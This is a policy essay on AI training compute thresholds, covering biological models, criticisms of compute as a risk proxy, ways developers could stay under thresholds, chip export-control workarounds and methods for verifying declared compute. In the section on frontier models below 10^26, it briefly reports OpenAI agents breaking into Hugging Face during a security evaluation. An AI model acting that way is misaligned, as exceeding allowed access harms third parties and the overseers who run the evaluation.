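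Biological models are the hardest case for a single compute threshold. They are far smaller than leading language models and have narrow abilities, but those abilities include designing proteins. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed this by setting a separate threshold for biological models of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. In effect, the order treated training on biological data as potentially much more dangerous than the same amount of training on ordinary text. No threshold now in force applies specifically to biological models.

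*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should put models like ESM3 in its top regulatory tier. ESM3 is a family of models that work with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. A user supplies part of a protein or some keywords about its purpose, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from failures, building and weaponisation.

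They give the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP on 771 billion tokens. Those numbers don't fit together. The standard estimate is:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 165 times less than the higher figure, which almost certainly belongs to the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. The correction makes the problem worse for compute thresholds. At 10^24, the largest version would have been well above the executive order's biological threshold of 10^23 and about a tenth of the way to the EU's. But Qureshi and colleagues are mainly worried about the smallest version, because anyone can download it and run it privately, while users reach the larger ones through a service with safety filters. The smallest version would have fallen below both thresholds, even if its developer had gone through the training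 data ten times.

Lowering the compute threshold would not bring ESM3 into the EU's top tier, because the Act reserves that tier for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines identify these models by training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP for the top tier, and the Act's criteria for doing so even mention biological sequences, but a model must first qualify as general-purpose.

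It is less certain that ESM3 is dangerous than that the EU's rules leave it out. Qureshi and colleagues call their judgements about the seven steps subjective, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. If those researchers are right, the threshold correctly excludes ESM3, but only by coincidence, because the model's low risk would have nothing to do with its compute or its lack of language.

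### Hooker's objection and the reply

Sara Hooker argued against using compute as a proxy for risk in a 2024 essay, when she led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) restates her case for policymakers. It argues that in many fields where thresholds work well, the measured quantity has a clear, well-evidenced relationship with harm, as low birth weight does with danger to an infant. Training compute has no such relationship with risk, because many things besides compute affect a model's capability, which is itself only one of many factors in risk.

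The evidence on capability is mostly about improvements that need little extra training compute. Developers get better models from the same compute by removing duplicates and poor material from the data. They can also fine-tune a model on instructions, train it on the output of a stronger one, let it reason step by step, or give it tools and documents to consult. New designs can matter more than any of these. The transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models and made possible much of what people now credit to scale. Cohere also describes a 2012 project in which Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

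Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems because it compares models by size rather than compute. Cohere notes that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse on tests than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon's developer trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so the estimates come to 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The smaller model still did better with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but much of the apparent failure of compute in such comparisons comes from using model size as a stand-in for it.

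Heim and Koessler replied the same year. They grant that Hooker raises relevant problems, but say that the essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the regulations that use them. A threshold that is only a first filter doesn't have to be precise. Most of Hooker's examples show why compute should not determine which safeguards a model needs, but almost nobody proposes that it should.

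The reply works well against over-inclusion, since an evaluation can clear a harmless model. It works badly against under-inclusion, because nobody has to evaluate a model below the threshold. Doctors accept false alarms from a screening test but worry about missed cases, because a follow-up test can correct a false alarm, while nobody follows up a clean result. A first filter can therefore be over-inclusive, but the low-compute improvements on Hooker's list push it toward under-inclusion.

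Heim and Koessler partly allow for this. They would add other measures, such as capability evaluations or the number of users, as scaling laws weaken. In 2024 they expected the relationship between compute and risk to shift gradually, which would give regulators time to add them.

### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest evidence so far that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high to catch leading models. He wrote that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his statement that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. He said that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some used considerably less compute than that. He attributed much of the recent progress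 to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations to single out the most advanced models. If a model trained with less compute can lead the field, the threshold misses some of the models it was meant to cover. McCandlish drew that conclusion, and Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said the incident fell outside the rules only because the threshold was 10^26. The incident is a rare case of actual harm against which to test compute as a proxy for risk, but laboratories keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders can't verify his account.

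The statement has the same weakness, as McCandlish gave no figures for individual models and no accounting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That removes the most obvious way the figure could mislead, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic counted the compute it used to generate training data, which the EU counts. McCandlish also didn't name the models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, guesses that several of the Opus models are below 10^26 and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it.

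If that guess is right, Anthropic is still a covered developer under the state laws, because one model above the threshold is enough, so it has to publish a safety framework. But the duties that attach to each covered model, such as a report before release, don't apply to the Claude models below the threshold. A company with the same methods but no model as large as Fable would not be covered at all.

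Nesov also guesses that the methods which became available in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If that is right and Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer using the newer methods could match it with about 10^26. Within a year or so, a model right at the threshold could therefore match one that was well above it when Anthropic trained it. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may take longer to match its models.

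### Older models above the line

The opposite mistake, covering models that lack high-impact capabilities, is more common in the EU, where the threshold is lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and will stay above the threshold unless the threshold is raised. A model from 2024 can't plausibly match the most advanced models at the end of 2026, so the presumption is wrong by the Act's own definition, and it becomes wrong for more models each year.

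The state laws instead concern whether a model could contribute to deaths or damage on a stated scale, and the arrival of better models doesn't make an old one less able to do so. An old model becomes a smaller concern if defences improve or if experience shows that people overestimated it. After the public has used a downloadable model for two years, regulators have evidence about its dangers that they could not have had at its release, but nobody can recall the model, whatever those dangers are.

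Compute can misrank recent models as well as old ones. GPT-4.5 probably took more compute than GPT-5 but scored below o3, so a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by compute in 2025 would have given the most attention to one that was no longer the company's most capable. The ranking would have been a harmless reason to evaluate GPT-4.5, but a poor way to decide which models to ignore.

### When loss falls faster

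*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation organisation METR, examines the losses that Pachocki published for 13 OpenAI models. All the losses were measured on the same test data, a part of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which groundbreaking mathematics appeared, would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

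Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement, so the line should flatten if compute grows at a steady rate. For it to bend like this instead, OpenAI must have suddenly used much more compute, found much better methods, or both.

An anonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that both happened and that neither is mysterious. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. The bend would then reflect OpenAI catching up, and the later rate would not continue. The blog post Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to the first part, since it finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are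 almost three years apart. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. The test data were limited, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which can alter the loss per token even if the model's ability stays the same.

It is also unclear how much capability the faster fall in loss has brought. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note from 5 December about why two capability indexes show no matching break. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. This would explain why capability rose from GPT-4o to o3 without a change in loss, and why loss dropped sharply in 2026 without a visible acceleration in capability. Pachocki anticipated some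 of these difficulties. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four that he named, including that loss doesn't capture advances outside pre-training and that nobody knows its floor, the E in the scaling law.

For a fixed threshold, the cause of the acceleration matters more than its speed. If OpenAI got its lower losses mainly by using more compute, its new models are further above 10^26 than its old ones, and the threshold easily covers them. If it got them mainly from better methods, other developers will learn those methods, and some will reach the same losses while staying below the threshold. We can't tell which explanation is right from the published losses, because OpenAI didn't release the training compute of each model with them.

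## Can a developer avoid the threshold without losing capability?

A developer can stay below 10^26 operations by training with less compute. Compute thresholds are said to resist circumvention because this normally makes the model weaker. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that avoids the rule this way also gives up some of what made its model risky. A threshold based on a benchmark score would lack this property, because a developer could hold down the score on one test without reducing the model's other abilities.

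The scaling curve from the previous section gives an idea of what a developer loses by staying below the threshold. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss 0.20 above the floor. A developer that had planned to use 10^27 would have reached 0.14, so it would give up a good deal. A developer that had planned to use 2 × 10^26 would have reached 0.18, so it would lose little by halving its run. The argument that avoiding the threshold sacrifices capability is therefore strong for developers far above the threshold but weak for those just over it. Every numerical limit has this problem at its edge. The problem would be more serious if developers could get far below the threshold and keep the same capability.

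Heim and Koessler's argument depends on a fixed training method and a complete, honestly reported compute count. It fails if a developer finds a method that needs less compute, moves useful computation outside the legal definition, or reports a false number.

### Avoidance and ordinary thrift

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argues that developers will cut compute regardless of the law, because compute costs money. He contrasts this with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks according to their size. Banks generally want to grow, so few will shrink to escape the rules. AI developers already want to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to use less.

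Ball is right that no developer pays for operations it doesn't need to reach a given result. But the leading developers keep aiming for better results, and they have mostly used efficiency gains to do larger runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. The compute used for frontier models still grew four- to fivefold a year. Efficiency gains weaken the threshold more behind the frontier, where developers with less money can match an earlier frontier model while staying below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this steady fall in compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance.

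A risky model below the threshold isn't covered by the law, whether its developer was avoiding the rule or saving money. In principle, a regulator could distinguish these motives by comparing many models. If developers were avoiding a threshold of 10^26 operations, unusually many models would fall just below it and few just above, a pattern economists look for around tax brackets. General progress would not produce this cluster. Outsiders can't run this test because developers keep their compute figures secret.

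A developer's incentive to avoid a threshold also depends on what the rules require above it. The American state laws mostly require publishing and reporting, which cost little compared with a training run worth tens of millions of dollars. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Developers would try harder to escape a ban than a reporting requirement, so a definition that works well for the state laws might fail under such an agreement.

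### Four gaps in the definition

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that can improve a model while adding little or nothing to the compute that a law counts. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, and much of their criticism concerns training stages that the order didn't mention.

| Gap | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
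|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No estimate of the saving; about 15% more compute should give a detectable improvement | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Up to about tenfold | Cover any model that learned from a model above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Lower the threshold for expanded models, from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25 |
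| Extra inference | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the computation per answer; more in mathematics and coding | Convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the total |

The estimates are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that they come from experiments that nobody designed to measure compute savings.

**Fine-tuning** could let a developer avoid the threshold if the law counts each stage of training separately. The developer could take a model from below the threshold and train it much further on general data, so that the total exceeded the threshold but neither stage did. The EU and the three states have largely closed this gap by adding the stages together. The gap may have mattered little in practice. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office assumed that no company had yet modified another developer's model heavily enough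 to take on the duties for systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos considered adding all the stages together but thought it impractical, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Their 15% rule would ignore small modifications. They reason that a 2% fall in loss is about the smallest that researchers can reliably detect, and use a scaling exponent of 0.15 to work out how much compute it takes:

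0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more compute

However, that exponent describes only the part of the loss above the floor E, and the calculation applies it to the whole loss. Suppose E is 1.60 and the model is 0.40 above it, for a total loss of 2.00. A 2% fall would bring the total to 1.96 and the gap to 0.36:

(0.36 / 0.40)^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.0, or twice the compute

By that reasoning, the law could ignore fine-tuning until it had doubled the total training compute. Even the 15% rule would have left out the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. Loss is a poor basis for the rule because it barely reflects such training.

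**Model reuse** mainly means distillation, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the output of an older one (the teacher). Training the teacher took a great deal of compute, but the student's own total may be small. Pistillo and Villalobos also include two reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, in which developers use a trained system to help train its successor.

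The tenfold figure averages over very different results. One student, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than its teacher, while reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors but only two to five times less to surpass them. Some of the other examples show only that the student was smaller, not that it kept its teacher's capability. In the one distillation experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot at equal performance, the best students saved 60% of the compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

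Covering every model distilled from a covered model is the simpler of the two remedies because it requires no estimate of the compute saved. But it would cover too much, including a tiny phone model distilled from a frontier model. The other remedy, lowering the threshold tenfold when a developer reuses another model, could affect almost every developer, since many now train partly on text that other models wrote.

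Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. New York's law would still cover this developer, because its definition includes developers that have trained such a model, whether or not they release it. Concealing the teacher would break the law. But the duties that attach to each covered model wouldn't apply to the student. The EU is more exposed to this tactic because, as Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Act's threshold requires oversight only once a developer places the model on the EU market.

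**Model expansion** starts with a small trained model, adds new parameters and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one that starts from random numbers. A law that counts the compute from both stages covers an expanded model if the total exceeds the threshold, but not if efficient expansion kept the total below it. The top of the 20–76% range comes from an image model. The same method saved 39% on BERT-Base and 60% on a small GPT model, and all three are tiny by current standards. These results don't show how much expansion would save on a model near 10^26. There is also no clear reason for a law to single out this technique when it ignores other improvements that save as much.

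### When extra inference pays

The gap is widest for inference, because none of the thresholds counts it. Pistillo and Villalobos take their estimates mainly from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, which Villalobos published with David Atkinson in 2023. It examines ways of using more computation on each answer, such as having a model reason in steps or produce many answers and select the best. As a rule of thumb, each technique could replace about nine-tenths of the training compute but would require somewhat more than ten times the computation per answer. Some of the evidence comes from programs that play the board game Hex.

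Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 and compensates by using 300 times as much computation per answer, which is around the middle of the range in the table. A model with 90 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to produce an ordinary answer of about 550 tokens.

Training compute saved: 10^26 − 10^24 = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

Extra computation per answer: (300 − 1) × 10^14 ≈ 3.0 × 10^16 FLOP

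Break-even point: (9.9 × 10^25) / (3.0 × 10^16) ≈ 3.3 billion answers

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe usage reaching billions of queries a day. At that scale, the extra computation for each answer would use up the compute saved by the smaller training run within days. Someone who wanted only a million answers would use 3 × 10^22 FLOP of extra computation, or 0.03% of the saving. At the price Heim and Koessler assume for training, the smaller run saves about $69 million, while the extra computation costs about two cents per answer, or about $21,000 for a million.

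The example makes several simplifications:

- It gives both models the same cost for an ordinary answer. The larger model would probably have about ten times as many parameters and cost ten times as much to run, but this raises the break-even point only to 3.4 billion.
- It prices an operation the same in training and in use. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate answers, so in money the saving would run out sooner.
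- It uses 300 times the computation for every answer. If the developer did so for only one answer in a hundred, the saving would last for about 330 billion answers, though the model would match the larger one only on those.
- It assumes that extra computation keeps helping all the way to 300 times, which depends on the task.

Ord is more worried about how far the substitution could go. He suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference. This roughly follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is then equivalent to an increase of 2.8 orders of magnitude in pre-training compute, from 10^24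 to about 10^26.8 FLOP.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea against benchmark results and found almost the same exchange rate: cutting training compute tenfold required about 25 times as much inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how long the gains last. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ord also expects plateaus, but thinks companies are quickly learning to push them back. The data partly support him, since the number of tokens at which scores peaked has generally grown.

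Replacing training compute with inference compute may take somewhat less inference compute than Ruiloba Portilla's figure suggests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.4. A model trained with less compute is also usually smaller, so it needs fewer operations for each token.

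More inference helps some tasks more than others. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, so more inference would widen the gap between them. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. The largest savings in the Epoch AI study came from tasks where a computer can easily check many attempts, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. Some cyberattacks resemble those tasks, because software can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Checking a design for a biological weapon would require laboratory work.

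These economics make the inference gap unattractive for a mass-market product, but they are much less reassuring about catastrophic misuse, where a few good answers may be enough. Ord points out that people seeking the information needed for chemical or biological weapons don't need to serve millions of customers. Someone other than the developer can also pay for the extra inference, since anyone who downloads a model can run it for longer.

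That makes Pistillo and Villalobos's remedy awkward. If a law added inference to the training total, the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Erben and colleagues would exclude downstream users' inference from a threshold aimed at developers, but count inference that forms part of training. Whether inference needs its own rules is a separate question. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference when they assess a model, as Ord notes, but only for models in the Act's top tier.

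### Chips designed to fit the rules

American export controls on AI chips show how a company can respond to a technical limit that keeps it out of a large market. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips, the second set at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both. About a month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance for AI but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later modified the newer H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800. Slower data exchange makes large training runs less efficient, but it didn't prevent them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

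The government redrafted the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange, so high processing performance alone was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips. These changes restricted the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on the government's performance scale, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance but more memory bandwidth, which is important for generating answers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China as well, though it agreed to grant licences that summer.

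The A800 is a clear case of circumvention, because Nvidia lowered one of the quantities the rule limited and kept most of the capability the government wanted to restrict. The H20 is more ambiguous, because the redrafted rule made Nvidia give up most of the chip's value for training but left it useful for inference. A threshold on training compute has the same gap, since it doesn't count the compute a developer uses for inference.

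The first chip rule was also easy to avoid because it covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could stay below whichever one required it to give up less. The cost requirement in the final version of California's SB 1047 would have created a similar loophole, because a developer with unusually cheap computing could have done a very large training run without being covered.

The comparison has limits. Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, so it had far more reason to redesign its product than AI developers have under the current thresholds. On the other hand, anyone could read the A800's specifications, whereas regulators know about a training run mainly from what the company reports.

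### Checking the declared figure

Erben and colleagues describe several ways to check whether a developer has reported its compute truthfully. The easiest is to ask for two estimates. One uses the size of the model and its training data, as in the formula C = 6ND. The other multiplies the number of chip-hours by the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time for Llama 3.1 405B and achieving roughly 40% of the top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second:

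(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two estimates agree to within about 16%. A regulator could derive a third estimate from the electricity the developer used.

Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference as implausible only if it were more than tenfold. The comparison can therefore expose a gross understatement, but not a developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and declared 0.9 × 10^26. It also relies on numbers from the developer, who can falsify them consistently.

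A regulator could instead test the finished model and use scaling laws in reverse to estimate how much pre-training compute it needed. If the model performs far better than its declared compute would predict, the regulator has reason to question the declaration. This method requires no access to company records and could also reveal a run that a developer never declared. But an unusually efficient developer, or one that had improved its model with reinforcement learning, would produce the same pattern as a false report, so the result can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation.

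Cloud providers have better evidence, because they know from billing and performance data how many chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and how long they ran. This gives an upper limit on the size of a training run without relying on the developer's word. The evidence is less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need help from other governments. Because of these legal difficulties, Erben and colleagues suggest that the EU could start by encouraging developers to request the records from their providers as proof of compliance.

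Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters to find undeclared training runs. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a map works only while large runs need large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many small sites, which would leave the total compute high but make it harder to detect. Its suggested responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though it concedes that a competent adversary might evade the internet providers' checks.

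Employees can expose a false report even when all the documents agree. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider whether AI companies need further protections. But regulators can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, because someone has to know the true total, recognise that the declared one is wrong and be willing to risk reporting it.

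More thorough monitoring is possible in theory. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing work and let auditors check the logs. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research, and argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be impressive for a company's total compute but might not be accurate enough for a threshold on single models. A company running a million H100s at 40% of top speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations a year. A 6% error could conceal seven training runs of 10^26 operations each.

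No developer is publicly known to have deliberately avoided an AI training compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to avoid one but give no example of a developer doing so. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that avoidance is rare, because the EU has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 and a model that successfully avoided the threshold would look like an ordinary efficient model.

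Anthropic's Claude models below 10^26 are the closest thing to a test case, and they seem to reflect efficiency rather than avoidance. IT之家 reports McCandlish's view that the threshold of 10^25 Anthropic now recommends would probably bring more Claude models under regulation, and might affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company designing its models to stay below 10^26 would have little reason to ask for that. McCandlish also said that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage. Under the state laws, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 doesn't have to reveal its compute to anyone. The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document its training compute and supply the figure on request, so the AI Office can at least ask about models just below the threshold.

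## Can developers tell what counts and whether they are covered?

Even a developer that wants to follow the law has to decide which of its computing counts as training, because a number such as 10^26 doesn't specify this. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standard method for measuring training compute existed, and Erben and colleagues said the same a year later. In the EU, mistakes can now lead to fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

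### What the rules tell developers to count

The simplest rule, from Heim and Koessler, counts only pre-training compute. California's SB 53, like the laws of New York and Illinois, also counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

California's definition doesn't mention generating training data, using a second model as a teacher, merging models or running failed experiments. A developer can't safely assume that these are exempt, because the statute lists what the total "shall include", and that wording doesn't make the list complete (text from the legal database Counsel Stack).

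The EU's rule is in Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the law's articles and that courts use to interpret them. The rule counts the computation used in every activity meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) later gave more detailed advice. Developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including anything that directly updates its parameters. They can leave out computation used for safety tests, for research that helped only through what people learned from it, and for recalculating intermediate results to save memory. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of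 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The guidelines also use "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^25 threshold, it means all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, it means only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. A growing company may have to track both totals.

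In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose three rules that could outlast particular training methods:

1. Developers include computation by default if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs for training that depend on the model's current state.
2. They estimate the total in two ways, from the hardware and from the size of the model and its data, and report the geometric mean.
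3. They don't have to track minor techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about one.

### One model, three totals

Suppose a developer spends its computation as follows:

| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 |
| Running a teacher model to produce outputs for the new model to imitate | 0.5 × 10^25 |
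| Generating synthetic text that other models could also use | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Heim and Koessler's rule counts only the first row:

8 × 10^25 = 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Erben and colleagues' first rule adds the reinforcement learning and the teacher's outputs, but leaves out reusable synthetic data:

(8 + 3 + 0.5) × 10^25 = 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP

Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, so all four rows count:

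(8 + 3 + 0.5 + 1.5) × 10^25 = 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

The same model is 20% below a threshold of 10^26 under one rule and 15% or 30% above it under the others. It is far above the EU's threshold under every rule.

No law in force counts only pre-training. California's SB 53 expressly counts both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which together come to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so this developer can tell that it is above the law's 10^26 threshold. If reinforcement learning had taken only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, those two stages would total 0.92 × 10^26. Adding the teacher's outputs would bring the total to 0.97 × 10^26, and adding the synthetic data as well would bring it to 1.12 × 10^26. The developer's duties would then depend on whether synthetic data counts, which the statute doesn't specify.

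### Is pre-training enough?

One of Heim and Koessler's three reasons for ignoring later stages was that scaling laws gave no basis for a cumulative total. That reason has weakened since Khatri and colleagues found a scaling law for reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler also thought the later stages were too small to matter, and for the models of 2024 they were mostly right. Erben and colleagues reconstructed the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B from Meta's report of about 9,000 training steps. They assumed 16,000 examples in each step and 1,000 tokens in each example:

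6 × (405 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 16,000 × 9,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about 1% of the model's pre-training compute, though the estimate relies on an educated guess about the number of examples per step. But for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the same study puts post-training at about 20% of the total. In the worked example above, reinforcement learning uses 37.5% as much compute as pre-training, which is enough by itself to push the model over 10^26. Developers of reasoning models can no longer treat the compute used in later stages as negligible.

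Heim and Koessler's practical objection has held up better. Many people fine-tune models that someone else trained, and measuring every version again would burden all of them for little benefit. But the original developer plans and pays for its own reinforcement learning, so it can easily add that compute to the total. A law can count the developer's later training stages and have a separate rule for other people who fine-tune the model.

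Counting only pre-training would still make a threshold clearer, because developers decide the size of the pre-training run before it begins. But this requires a clean boundary between training stages, and Erben and colleagues expect that boundary to blur as developers move from separate training runs to continuous updates.

### Where the rules disagree

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | SB 53 |
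|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Counts reinforcement learning; doesn't mention self-play |
| A teacher's outputs | Count, unless they are public | Count | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Reusable synthetic data | Count if private, including rejected samples | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Add the compute behind the combined weights | Count a shared base once and add the separate training | Not mentioned |
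| Failed experiments | Leave out if people only learned from them | Leave out | Not mentioned |

**Self-play** shows why a rule should count more than the computation that adjusts parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, or about 0.2% of the total. They also count the other 99.8%, because the moves came from the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different one.

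Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own training data. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N, where N is the number of parameters. Suppose the model makes ten attempts of equal length at each problem and the developer trains it on the best one. Each token in the chosen attempt then requires about 20N operations for generation and 6N for training, or 26N in total.

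The European Commission wants developers to include discarded data, as when a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10. Counting these attempts the same way gives the full 26N. The annex to Erben and colleagues' study lets developers leave out computation whose outputs never feed into an update, which reduces the figure to 8N. If the 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the example were of this kind, only 0.9 × 10^25 would remain, and the total under their rule would fall from 1.15 × 10^26 to 0.94 × 10^26. Some methods also use the failed attempts to update the model, so developers using those methods could not leave any of this computation out.

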